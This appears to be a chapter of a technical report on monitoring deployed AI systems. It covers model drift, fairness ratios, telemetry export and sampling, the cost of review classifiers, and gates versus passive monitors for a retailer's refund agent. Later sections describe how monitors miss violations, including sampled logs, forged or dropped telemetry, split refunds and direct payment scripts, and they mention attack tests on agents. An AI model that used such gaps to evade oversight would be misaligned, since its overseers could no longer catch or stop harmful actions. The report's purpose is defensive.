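Among the highest-scoring tenth of veterans, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. By the final year, the higher false-alarm rate meant that 18,288 more veterans were wrongly flagged as high-risk. Overall accuracy barely changed because the score correctly left about 88% of veterans unflagged, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

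The average score would have been just as misleading. It was 3.9% in both December 2018 and December 2019, but the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died within the next 90 days fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. The second 90-day period ended as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States. Many inputs did shift later in the pandemic, especially those recording hospital and clinic use. Kolla and colleagues suspected that these shifts caused the decline in the model's performance, but when they retrained the model without these inputs, its performance declined just as much.

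Their yearly totals suggest a simpler explanation, that precision fell mostly because hospital stays and deaths became less common. The score flagged about 48% of the veterans who later went into hospital or died, both at the start and at the end. With that share unchanged, the lower rate in 2021 would have given a precision of about 14.4%, almost exactly what they found. The score still ranked veterans about as well as before, but it overstated how many were in danger.

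Brauer and colleagues test separately whether a model still ranks people correctly and whether its probabilities are still at the right level, because the two faults need different repairs. An insurer can recalibrate the model if only the level is wrong. If the ranking has deteriorated, the insurer has to refit the model, which may change individual customers' prices a lot. Recalibration would help the retailer because the retailer approves customers below a fixed probability. Kolla and colleagues note that it would do little for the veterans' score, because clinics use each patient's rank, which recalibration usually preserves.

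This study's analysis began in 2023, too late to catch the drift as it happened. Outcomes were available after 90 days, so a regular check could have found the first large drop in spring 2020.

### Differences between groups

A retailer that wants to know whether its engine treats groups differently usually starts with the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If the engine approves 60% of men and 48% of women, the ratio is 0.80. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign under a rule of thumb from US employment practice. Like the PSI limits, this threshold is a convention and doesn't account for sample size.

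Small groups make the ratio unreliable. If the 48% comes from 1,000 women, the true ratio probably lies between about 0.75 and 0.85. If it comes from 25 women, the plausible range is about 0.47 to 1.13, which includes severe disadvantage and a slight advantage. The retailer could combine several months of data for small groups, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty. If the retailer ran one independent test a week for a year, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. With six group comparisons a week, it should expect about 16. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) makes the same point about daily calibration checks. Waiting for a second alarm before acting reduces the number of false alarms, but they still accumulate with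 repeated testing.

Methods designed for continuous monitoring limit false alarms over the whole period. One approach keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, a properly constructed score has no more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however often the retailer looks at it. Running totals like those Dubey used for agents can also work. In simulations for *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), they kept false alarms near the intended 5% when accuracy was constant, while repeated uncorrected tests produced far more. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a running total for calibration that doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it suits a layer outside the production logic.

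Many lenders can't calculate these ratios because they don't hold data on applicants' race or gender. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that lenders usually can't use either in a credit model. An engine without this data can still treat groups differently, because a postcode or job title may carry much of the same information. The retailer could ask applicants to volunteer the data and store the answers where the engine can't use them, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

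The retailer could also guess each applicant's group from names and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, and the guesses are right 80% of the time for both. Applicants guessed to be in the first group then have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57%, and those guessed to be in the second have a rate of 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48%. The measured ratio is 0.84, so the retailer would see no warning.

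Even an accurate ratio doesn't show why approval rates differ. The engine may misjudge one group, or a campaign may have attracted applicants with lower incomes from it. Comparing predicted with actual defaults in each group helps separate these explanations. As Białek and colleagues mention, a model can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong for a minority. The retailer can make this comparison only for approved customers, so it might find that the engine overestimates risk among the women it approved, but not how many reliable women it turned away.

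### Running a second model on the same applicants

Besides comparing one engine's results over time, a retailer can compare two engines on the same applicants. In shadow mode, which Dhyey Mavani describes in a guest post on VentureBeat, a second model receives the live inputs but does not influence decisions. The layer stores the second model's answers beside the production engine's. In a champion–challenger test, by contrast, the second model decides a share of real cases.

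Suppose both models approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants but disagree about 600 people.

| | Shadow model approves | Shadow model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Production engine approves** | 5,700 | 300 |
| **Production engine refuses** | 300 | 3,700 |

The retailer would miss this disagreement if it compared only the approval rates, since they match. A year later, it can check the 300 customers whom only the production engine approved. If 15% of them defaulted, compared with 5% of approved customers overall, the shadow model was probably right to refuse many of them. The retailer can't check the 300 whom only the shadow model would have approved, because they never got credit. Shadow mode can therefore show that a second model would have avoided bad loans, but not that it would have approved good customers whom the engine refused. A champion–challenger test can show both, but it lets an unproven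 model make decisions about real people.

Solozobov also recommends using disagreement between models to detect concept drift before outcomes arrive. His own reasoning about input monitors suggests that this won't work with two fixed models. Both calculate their answers from the same inputs, so if the inputs don't change, the rate of disagreement won't either, even if repayment collapses. If the retailer regularly retrains the second model on recent outcomes, growing disagreement between it and the old engine would suggest that the old relation between inputs and repayment no longer holds, but the retailer still has to wait for those outcomes.

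A shadow run can reveal practical faults much sooner. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends a silent phase to check whether data arrive on time and how many alerts a model would produce. The retailer could use a shadow run to check whether a new engine can handle missing income data or takes too long to respond.

The second model should use a copy of the production engine's inputs. If it requests its own credit report for each applicant, it may get newer data than the engine had, and the comparison will be unfair. The request may also appear on the applicant's credit file as another enquiry, which could lower the score the engine gives her next time.

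## How does monitoring avoid slowing or breaking production?

When the refund agent finishes a step, the instrumentation library has to record it without making the customer wait for the record to reach the governance layer. The usual solution is to do only a tiny part of the work immediately and the rest later, preferably on another machine.

### How a record leaves the agent

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the part of the library that runs inside the program, describes a standard "batching processor". A span passes through it like this:

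1. The agent finishes a step, and the library adds the span to a queue in memory. The agent waits for this, but it needs no disk or network.
2. A background task sends the waiting spans in batches, by default when 512 have built up or five seconds have passed.
3. The Collector, which can run on a separate machine, receives the batch and does the slower processing.
4. If the receiver can't keep up and the queue reaches its default limit of 2,048 spans, the library drops further spans.

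OpenTelemetry's libraries shouldn't block the application by default, and they shouldn't use unlimited memory. When the receiver stops responding, a library can meet both requirements only by discarding records. Background export is therefore fail-open, meaning the application keeps running even when monitoring records are lost.

If a busy service produces 1,000 spans a second and its connection to the Collector hangs, the queue fills in about two seconds. By default, the library waits up to 30 seconds before it cancels an export. Some 30,000 spans arrive in that time and the library loses roughly 28,000 of them, but the service keeps running and its customers notice nothing.

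The library can also lose records when nothing has failed. It waits for each export to finish before starting the next, so if each export takes *T* seconds, it can send at most 512/*T* spans a second. At 0.6 seconds per export, that is about 850. The queue would fill in 14 seconds, and the library would then lose about 15% of the records until the load dropped.

A larger queue gives only a little more time. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends 4,096 to 8,192 spans in production, which would last four to eight seconds in this example. OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*, the Go version, has an option to make the program wait when the queue is full. That preserves the records, but a broken monitor could then stop refunds. The Collector has a queue too, and according to Dash0, a monitoring vendor, it also drops data by default. If a team sets it to block instead, a long failure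 backs up into the application's own queue, which then starts dropping spans.

The retailer has much less traffic than this. If its agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day at ten spans each, it produces about 0.6 spans a second on average, and the default queue would take about an hour to fill. But the queue is in the agent's memory, so a crash would still destroy any spans waiting in it.

A few missing spans rarely matter to an engineer studying response times, but they can cause errors when a monitor checks rules. If the library drops the record of an approval, the monitor will report a violation that never happened, and if it drops the record of a refund, the monitor will miss a real violation. These losses happen under heavy load or during faults, when an agent is also more likely to do something unusual.

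The retailer can at least count the spans it loses. OpenTelemetry defines a metric, still at the "Development" stage, that labels spans dropped because of a full queue as "queue_full". The metric counts a span as successfully processed once the library hands it to the exporter, even if the span never arrives, so the retailer should also compare the number of spans sent with the number received. For refunds, the payment ledger is a better check.

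Dapper, Google's tracing system, reduced the problem by writing spans to a local file and then collecting them. A broken connection then only delays the records, as long as the disk has room. Sigelman and colleagues found that half of the data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. A monitor that reads such records should allow time for late ones to arrive before reporting a missing approval.

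### Why sampling suits engineers but not auditors

Dapper is also the main historical source for sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a Google web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 added 2.1% to response time, which was within the measurement error of 2.5%. Tracing one in 1,024, the rate used in the first production version, made no measurable difference.

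So small a sample was enough because, in a high-volume service, a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. If a fault slows 10,000 searches, the sample will contain about ten of them, and an engineer may need only one or two. An auditor usually needs every violation. If a share *p* of traces is kept at random and there are *n* violations in separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one is

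*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a retailer keeps a random 1% of traces and ten traces contain violations, the chance of keeping at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The retailer would probably conclude that its agent had committed no violations. Even if it kept 99% of traces, it would have about a 10% chance of losing at least one of the ten.

Sampling weakens rules that connect several traces more than rules that check a single trace. The retailer's limit on total refunds per order should catch two unapproved refunds of $70, but if the agent issues them in separate conversations, a 1% sample will include both only once in 10,000 cases.

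Head sampling, which decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, adds the least overhead because the library does almost no work for traces it won't keep. The library decides using the trace identifier or the few details known at that point, and child spans normally follow that decision. OpenTelemetry gives an example that keeps all checkouts, no health checks and 10% of everything else. Rules like these wouldn't help the retailer, because every conversation with the refund agent begins with the same `POST /messages` span, before anyone knows whether it will lead to a refund. OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, so the retailer should check whether its engineers have changed that.

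Tail sampling, which happens after a trace has ended, can use the trace's contents to decide whether to keep it. For example, the Collector could keep every trace with a call to `issue_refund` and 1% of the others. But the agent still has to record and send everything, so tail sampling saves storage without reducing the load on the agent. The Collector must also hold each trace until it seems complete, and a manager's approval the next morning may arrive too late to be included. Some late sampling ignores the contents. To save space, Dapper's collectors turned each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and discarded the whole trace if the number was above a limit.

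Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that it is impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call its agents make. They recommend monitoring risky agents more heavily than harmless ones, and cite network security teams, who learned to log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Ranking agents by risk makes sense, but packet sampling, like Dapper's sampling, can miss a single event that matters. The retailer could log the amount, order number and approval for every refund its agent handles, and full prompts for only some. That would be safer than leaving some refunds out of the log entirely.

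### Five separate costs

A vendor that claims "2% overhead" may mean any of several kinds of overhead, which may affect different teams. The table lists each kind separately, using Sigelman and colleagues' figures for Dapper.

| Cost | Where it falls | Dapper at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | On the customer who is waiting | 16.3% more when tracing every search, no measurable change at 1 in 1,024 |
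| Processor and memory | On the machine that runs the system | Collecting the files took at most 0.3% of one processor core and very little memory |
| Network | Between the system and the layer | 426 bytes per span, under 0.01% of traffic |
| Storage | On the layer | Over 1 terabyte a day, even after the first round of sampling |
| Model-based review | Wherever the reviewing model runs | None |

The 16.3% figure probably overstates the delay for an agent. Creating a span took about 0.2 microseconds on Google's machines in 2010. Writing records to disk took more time, in a service where one search could involve thousands of machines. Creating ten spans would add about two microseconds to a refund that takes most of a minute. The operating-system monitors AgentSight and AgentLoupe, which do more work per event, added at most 8% to the tasks in their tests.

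Storage depends mostly on whether the records include prompts. At 426 bytes a span, a service that produces 1,000 spans a second needs about 37 gigabytes a day. If each span also held 20 kilobytes of text, it would need 1.7 terabytes a day. The retailer's 50,000 daily spans would take up about 1 gigabyte even with the text, so it has little reason to sample them.

### The cost of a reviewing model

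The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for model-based review. Its constitutional classifiers are models that read users' exchanges with Claude and stop answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A passive judge that reads the same text needs similar computation, although it can't interrupt a reply as these classifiers can.

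*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the first version of the system added 23.7% to the computation needed by the guarded model. That version used two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, both built from a smaller model. The estimate is based on the computation needed for the text in a sample of real traffic, and it assumes efficient software. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase for the current version at roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computation, since the classifier would still need the same amount.

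Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain where the saving came from in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They also list a 3.5% overhead for the new system, but this is relative to the previous classifiers, not to the model. If those classifiers added about 24%, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's "roughly 1%".

The new system checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that takes more compute. Srikumar and Nguyen cite this saving in compute as an example of the infrastructure enterprises need. But a company that rents a model usually can't read its internal numbers, and a monitoring layer that read them would no longer be outside the production logic.

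An outside layer can still use two stages. If the first stage costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, then

*average cost = c₁ + e × c₂*

Cunningham and colleagues also built a version with two external classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it, so together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second on everything. The total reduction for this version was larger, 5.4-fold, because they also switched to newer models and improved the software.

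The retailer could do better by running rules first, since they cost almost nothing. If the rules passed 5% of traces to a judge, the cost of the judge would fall by 95%. The judge would not read the other 95% of traces, including any rude replies or invented promises, unless the retailer also sent it a random sample.

### How an observer can still cause an outage

Background export protects the agent from a slow receiver but not from a crash in the instrumentation library. A log exporter on the same server can also take processor time from the agent, which is why Google ran Dapper's collection program at the lowest possible priority.

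Rate limits are easier to overlook. Suppose the model provider limits the retailer's account to a million tokens a minute. The agent uses 700,000 at busy times, and a judge on the same account needs another 400,000. The total exceeds the limit, so the provider will reject some requests, including some of the agent's. Customers then get errors even though the judge runs separately from the agent's code. A separate account or quota for the judge prevents this.

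Telemetry can also overload shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage on December 11, 2024, when all its services were badly degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. A new telemetry service had overwhelmed the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across OpenAI's machines. According to a passage quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), every machine in a cluster began making requests, each creating load that grew with the size of the cluster. Ten times as many machines would create about a hundred times the load, so a trial on a small cluster could look harmless.

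Faults in the kernel are the most dangerous because they can take down the whole machine. The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitor, Falcon, that runs partly as a driver inside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of July 19, 2024, to a type of detection rule, introduced in February, that had 21 fields when the monitor supplied values for only 20. This caused no trouble for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked that field. The monitor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

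The update contained configuration data and no new code. The rule type had passed a stress test, and the program that validated the new rule approved it because it also assumed there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike has since added a check for missing values. It now also tests each new rule, releases rules in stages, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

A governance layer also gets new rules whenever the retailer changes its refund policy. A faulty rule can crash only the layer if the layer is a separate program that reads copies of traces, but the same rule could stop every refund if it ran in a blocking gateway or a kernel driver. The eBPF verifier offers some protection against the kind of error CrowdStrike made, but a program it approves can still slow the machine.

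### Testing a claim of non-interference

The retailer can test a vendor's claim by running the same workload several times with the monitor and several times without it, mixing the order so that a temporary slowdown doesn't affect only one set of runs. The load should match the busiest hour of the year, because queues, processors and rate limits cause little trouble until they are near capacity.

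Average response times can hide serious delays. If a monitor delays 2% of the agent's model and tool calls by three seconds, the average call takes only 0.06 seconds longer, but the slowest 1% take about three seconds longer. A refund with four model calls and three tool calls has a 13% chance of at least one such delay. The retailer should therefore compare the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of calls finish, with and without the monitor. Measuring it reliably requires thousands of calls.

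Standard benchmarks cover only part of this. The benchmark OpenTelemetry recommends for its libraries creates 10,000 spans a second by default and measures processor and memory use, with at least ten repeats. Its test receiver accepts every batch immediately. The benchmark is useful for comparing libraries, but it can't show how monitoring affects the agent's slowest calls or what happens when the receiver fails. The retailer has to cause those failures itself, on a test copy of the agent.

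| Fault to cause | What the agent should do | What should happen to the records |
|---|---|---|
| The Collector refuses connections | Respond as quickly as before | The library counts the lost spans and logs a warning |
| The Collector accepts data but never replies | Respond as quickly as before, without using more and more memory | The same, once the queue is full |
| The agent restarts while the Collector is down | Restart within a set time limit | The last spans may be lost, but the gap is visible |
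| A new rule crashes the layer | Continue normally | The layer raises an alarm about itself and checks the backlog later |
| The judge uses up its quota | Continue normally | Unreviewed traces wait in line |

Teams can easily forget to test a restart while the Collector is down. OpenTelemetry warns that a library may block the application at shutdown while it sends its remaining data, so a Collector outage could slow down an urgent release.

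Tests with the monitor on and off should compare outputs as well as speed. The credit engine should give exactly the same scores to the same applications in both cases. The refund agent's outcomes may vary from run to run even without a monitor, so the retailer has to compare rates, such as the share of requests that end in a refund, an escalation or an error.

The retailer should also decide beforehand how much interference it would accept, because finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. When Dapper traced 1 in 1,024 requests, measured response time fell by 0.2%, with an error of 2.5%, so a slowdown of about 2% is still possible. A vendor could more usefully claim, for example, that at peak load, with the Collector disconnected, the 99th-percentile response time rises by less than 50 milliseconds, with 95% confidence.

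## When is watching enough, and when must a control hold the action?

The retailer's monitor may report an unapproved $140 refund within seconds, but by then the agent has paid the customer. To prevent the payment, a control must hold the request until a check finishes. Ferrando's framework, AgenticRV, therefore separates events that a monitor only observes from those that wait for its decision. He also works out what information a monitor needs to decide correctly, and what other conditions must be met for a correct decision to prevent an action.

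### What the monitor has to tell apart

In symbols, Ferrando's test for sufficient records is that, for any two possible histories *h₁* and *h₂* of the system,

*obs(h₁) = obs(h₂) ⇒ answer(h₁) = answer(h₂)*

Here *obs(h)* stands for the records that the monitor receives from history *h*. No monitor can be exact if its records fail this test, as in the earlier example of the erased incident identifiers. Ferrando also proves that an exact monitor is possible if the records pass, because each possible input then has a single right answer for the monitor to return.

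Suppose a manager approves a $140 refund and the agent pays it. In a second case, she learns after approving it that the customer's bank has already returned the money, and she withdraws her approval a minute before the agent pays. The agent doesn't check again, so its trace is the same in both cases. A monitor that reads only this trace must pass both refunds or reject both. The retailer can fix this only by giving the monitor records from the approval application.

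Such ambiguity does more harm when the monitor can block. If a passive monitor flags both refunds, a reviewer spends a few minutes on each, but if a gate rejects both, a customer who is owed $140 has to wait. Ferrando points out that rejecting ambiguous requests can keep unsafe ones out but doesn't recover the missing information.

Filtering can also remove information that a rule needs. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval no more than six steps before the action, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. If an engineer filters out routine steps to save space, an old approval will look recent and the action will pass.

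Some rule sets need more than one monitor. In another test, Ferrando ran 34 scripted actions, six of them unsafe. One monitor tracked approvals but did not receive the text of outgoing reports, and the other read the reports but had no record of approvals. Each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones.

### What it takes to prevent an action

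Ferrando proves that if four conditions hold, no completed action will break a rule. The table applies these conditions to the retailer's limit on total refunds per order.

| Condition | For the refund agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every action that the rule covers passes through a decision point | All refunds go through the gateway | A script with the payment password contacts the payment service directly |
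| Checks and actions happen one at a time, so each check uses the true history | The gateway finishes one refund on an order before it checks the next | Two $70 refunds arrive together, and each check finds that the agent has paid nothing yet |
| A mandatory check, which the action waits for, rejects everything that would break the rule | The refund waits until the gateway has added up the order's refunds | The check covers only single refunds |
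| A rejection, or a failure of the check, really stops the action | The payment service never receives the request | The gateway crashes and lets requests through |

The second condition is easy to overlook because the rule itself can be correct. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that records a reservation before it lets an action run, so that an agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. If the retailer reserved amounts in the same way, the gateway would reject the second $70 request because $70 would already be reserved on the order.

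The history can also change during the hours or days between an approval and a payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before it pays, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's controller records the facts behind each approval and checks just before payment whether any of them has changed.

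Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, including 23 actions that should not have gone ahead. When the controller checked each approval only once, 15 of the 23 took effect, compared with one when it checked again before execution. Rechecking also raised the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14, out of 43. They deliberately made the check-once version unable to recheck, and they acknowledge that an ordinary rule check at the moment of payment would detect many of the same changes. The retailer could add such a check by having the gateway look up the approval again just before it releases the money.

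A gate also has to treat blocked attempts differently from completed actions. Suppose a monitor marks the $100 rule as broken when the agent requests an unapproved refund, and the gate blocks all refunds while the mark remains. One blocked attempt would then stop every later refund, including approved ones. Ferrando recommends judging each request against what has actually happened and logging blocked attempts in a separate audit record. Resetting the monitor after each rejection isn't safe, because it could erase approvals that still apply.

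#### Rules that no gate can enforce

Some rules can be monitored but not enforced. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a control can stop from actions that it can only observe. One of its example rules forbids logins for a set time after a failure. A control can enforce this rule by refusing the logins, even though it can't prevent the failure. Another rule requires a delivery within a set time after a request. No control can enforce this rule by blocking actions, because the passing of time breaks it.

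The retailer has rules of both kinds. Its gateway can't stop a bank from reversing a charge, but it can refuse any later refund on that order. If the retailer promises to pay approved refunds within 14 days, blocking can't help it keep that promise, but a passive monitor can help by alerting someone on day 12 if a refund is still unpaid.

Whether the retailer can stop a refund also depends on where it installs the control. A gateway in front of the payment service can stop the refund, but a program that reads the payment ledger can only report it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) makes the general point that whether an event is controllable depends on the deployment.

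The retailer can only observe, not block, much of what it monitors in its credit engine. For example, if women's approval rate falls over three months, no single refusal is the violation, so a gate has no individual decision to hold.

### Can telemetry trigger a response fast enough?

A layer that reads telemetry might still prevent harm if it reacted quickly. Pathak and Jain tested this idea in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. In their system, GAAT, each OpenTelemetry span has a digital signature and fields for the data's type, sensitivity, legal jurisdiction and lineage (the chain of agents that passed it on). A policy engine checks the stream against 25 rules, and a separate component can raise an alert, flag or redirect an action, or quarantine an agent.

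Pathak and Jain compared GAAT with four alternatives on an e-commerce system that processed personal data from the EU and used five agents to handle orders. They ran 500 synthetic operations ten times and inserted 25 violations into each run. The violations covered missing consent, biased outcomes, data sent to the wrong region and unauthorised access.

| System | How it works | Violations prevented | Reported delay | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
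|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Shows OpenTelemetry data in Langfuse, with no automatic response | 27.1% | 15.2 s | 0.0% |
| Agent-boundary checks | Check each agent's inputs and outputs, in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 45 ms | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | Holds each operation for a policy check | 89.4% | 340 ms | 1.8% |
| Cedar | Applies Amazon's authorisation rules | 76.8% | 112 ms | 2.5% |
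| GAAT | Checks enriched telemetry and responds | 98.3% | 8.4 ms | 0.9% |

The delays aren't all comparable. GAAT's 8.4 milliseconds is the median time to detect a violation, and the median time until it responds is 127 milliseconds. The gateway's 340 milliseconds covers the whole process.

The prevention rates are based on 250 violations, but three of the rates don't correspond to a whole number of violations. For example, 98.3% of 250 is 245.75. With so few cases, an observed rate of about 98% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 96% to a little over 99%, a wider range than the 97.1% to 99.2% that Pathak and Jain report.

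The reported timing is hard to reconcile with the definition of prevention. A violation counts as prevented only if GAAT blocked the operation before it finished, but the delay is measured from the end of the span, when the step is already over. If the span records a refund, a response 127 milliseconds after it ends can't stop that refund. GAAT could still stop the next step in a chain, such as one agent forwarding personal data it has just received from another. The dashboard takes 15 seconds to detect a violation and has no automatic response, so it should have prevented nothing under this definition, yet it scored 27.1%.

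The alternatives also lacked access to the lineage data. In one of the paper's examples, an order agent passes an EU customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each transfer looks acceptable on its own, so a system needs the whole chain to detect the violation. When Pathak and Jain removed the added context from GAAT, 12.4% of violations escaped, slightly more than the gateway's 10.6%. This suggests GAAT did better mainly because it had more information, and a gateway with the same lineage data might do just as well.

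Pathak and Jain also report 99.7% prevention on 12,000 traces in which any violations arose naturally, a figure they consider more representative of real use. But they say the remaining 0.3% was about 37 violations, which is 0.3% of all the traces. Unless nearly every trace contained a violation, the prevention rate must have been lower. For example, if 600 traces contained a violation, the rate would have been about 94%.

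GAAT uses telemetry, but it is also less external than a monitor that only reads existing logs. Someone has to instrument every agent, give it a signing key and tag its data, which is much more work.

#### Forged and missing records

When a layer acts on telemetry, attackers have a reason to tamper with that telemetry. Pathak and Jain tested forged, replayed, and missing records. They also compared failing closed, which denies high-risk operations that GAAT can't verify, with failing open.

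| Attack | Setting | Detected | Got through | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged records | Fail-closed | 98.7% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forged records | Fail-open | 98.7% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Repeated records | Fail-closed | 99.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Missing records | Fail-closed | 92.3% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Missing records | Fail-open | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |

Failing closed against forged records stopped most of what would otherwise have got through, but it also disrupted some legitimate work. It reduced availability even more when records were missing, with no measured benefit. The two settings may have the same 7.7% because the figure counts only omissions that GAAT failed to detect.

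GAAT checks for missing records using a statistical model of the usual order of events. A payment by the refund agent with no prior approval request, for example, would look unusual. Pathak and Jain trained the model on 8,000 normal traces and set the alarm to flag scores in the range of the lowest 5% of those traces. If live traffic resembled them, about one normal sequence in 20 would set off an alarm. A retailer with 5,000 refund requests a day would get about 250 false alarms daily, too many to justify stopping refunds automatically.

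### Inside or outside the system?

Evidence for holding outputs until they are checked is sometimes used to argue for embedded controls. In *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, Al Shehri (2026) ran the same checks on a fraud detection model's answers before and after release. The checks detected the same 104 faulty outputs in both positions, but only the checks before release prevented them, which reduced the cost of released errors by 82%. The difference in prevention follows from the design, since a check that runs after release can't prevent it. Al Shehri's gate sits between the model and whoever receives the answer, so an external gateway in the same position could have done the same. His experiment therefore supports holding outputs, whether the control is embedded or external.

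The main argument for an external control is independence. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) object that a check inside the agent's process can fail along with the agent. The same team also maintains the check and the agent, under the same deadlines. A developer who needs to clear a backlog of refunds could raise the refund limit in the code, and a separate compliance team might never find out.

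Oswal and Cadeddu sell an external control system but admit that such controls can fail unnoticed. One of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready. A separate team still has to test the control layer.

An external layer can also apply one standard to systems from several vendors. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu of the software company meshIQ recommends a single policy engine with an adapter for each agent framework. His example is the retailer's own rule, which holds refunds above $100 for a person to review. But he adds that some frameworks have no reliable point for intercepting an action before it runs. The same rule could then block refunds in one agent but only report them in another.

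Passive monitoring is also quick to adopt, since the system needs no rebuilding or retesting. This advantage shrinks once the layer starts to block actions. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on simulated customer-service tasks with five small and medium-sized models. The gate reduced the number of forbidden actions the agents carried out from at least 33 to none, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the gate also returned the broken rule and a possible remedy, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the result without the gate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that enforcement on such tasks could improve compliance without reducing success.

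A stricter policy interfered much more with legitimate work. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The retailer should therefore retest its refund agent before turning on a blocking gateway, even if nobody has changed the agent's code.

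Setting up a gate can also take a lot of work. Oswal and Cadeddu report that an agent under their system needs several times as much code as an equivalent agent without it, although later agents can reuse most of that code. Each agent also needs a helper program to manage its credentials.

One advantage of embedded controls is direct access to context. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) emphasises that whether a step is acceptable depends on the steps before it, and code inside the refund agent already has the conversation and the order in memory. An external layer has to collect that information and may get it late or incomplete. But context can also mislead the agent, for example if a customer falsely writes that a manager has already approved the refund. Sankar and colleagues' gate ignores such claims and checks the order database and a record of earlier events. A single agent also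 lacks the view across agents that GAAT used to detect data passing between them.

Embedded controls can act before harm occurs even when the agent has no connection to a central service. In the opinion piece *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić imagines a medical device deciding at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. He argues that outside platforms can't enforce rules at that moment, so the rules should be built into the device. This argument is persuasive for a device that may lose its connection, but weaker for the refund agent, which has to contact the payment service anyway and can usually wait for a gateway.

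An embedded rule also makes a mismatch between policy and behaviour less likely. If the refund function rejects amounts above $100, the system applies that limit, whereas an external monitor might still use $100 after the retailer has raised the limit to $150. But this is true only if the rule is part of the code that carries out the action. The agents that broke the rules in Sankar and colleagues' test had the policy in their instructions, so putting a rule in the prompt isn't enough. Embedded rules can also take more work to update, because a company with twenty agents may have twenty copies of the same rule.

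Oswal and Cadeddu accept that controls inside the agent are simpler and sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation and never has to prove its conduct to outsiders. The retailer's refund agent comes close to this description. The retailer could reasonably put the $100 limit in the refund function and use an external monitor to confirm from the payment ledger that the limit works. If the agent can also run its own scripts, as in the earlier example, its set of actions is no longer small or fixed, and the argument for an external gate is stronger.

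### What does a delay cost?

Suppose a fault causes the agent to approve every refund request during a busy sale, when it issues a refund every two seconds. All figures here are illustrative. If the monitor takes 15 seconds to detect the first wrongful refund, the agent issues seven more during that delay. If a person then takes ten minutes to respond, the total number of refunds passes 300. At the retailer's normal pace of 5,000 requests a day, or about one every 17 seconds, the agent would usually issue no more refunds during the 15-second delay, but it would still issue about 35 during the ten-minute response.

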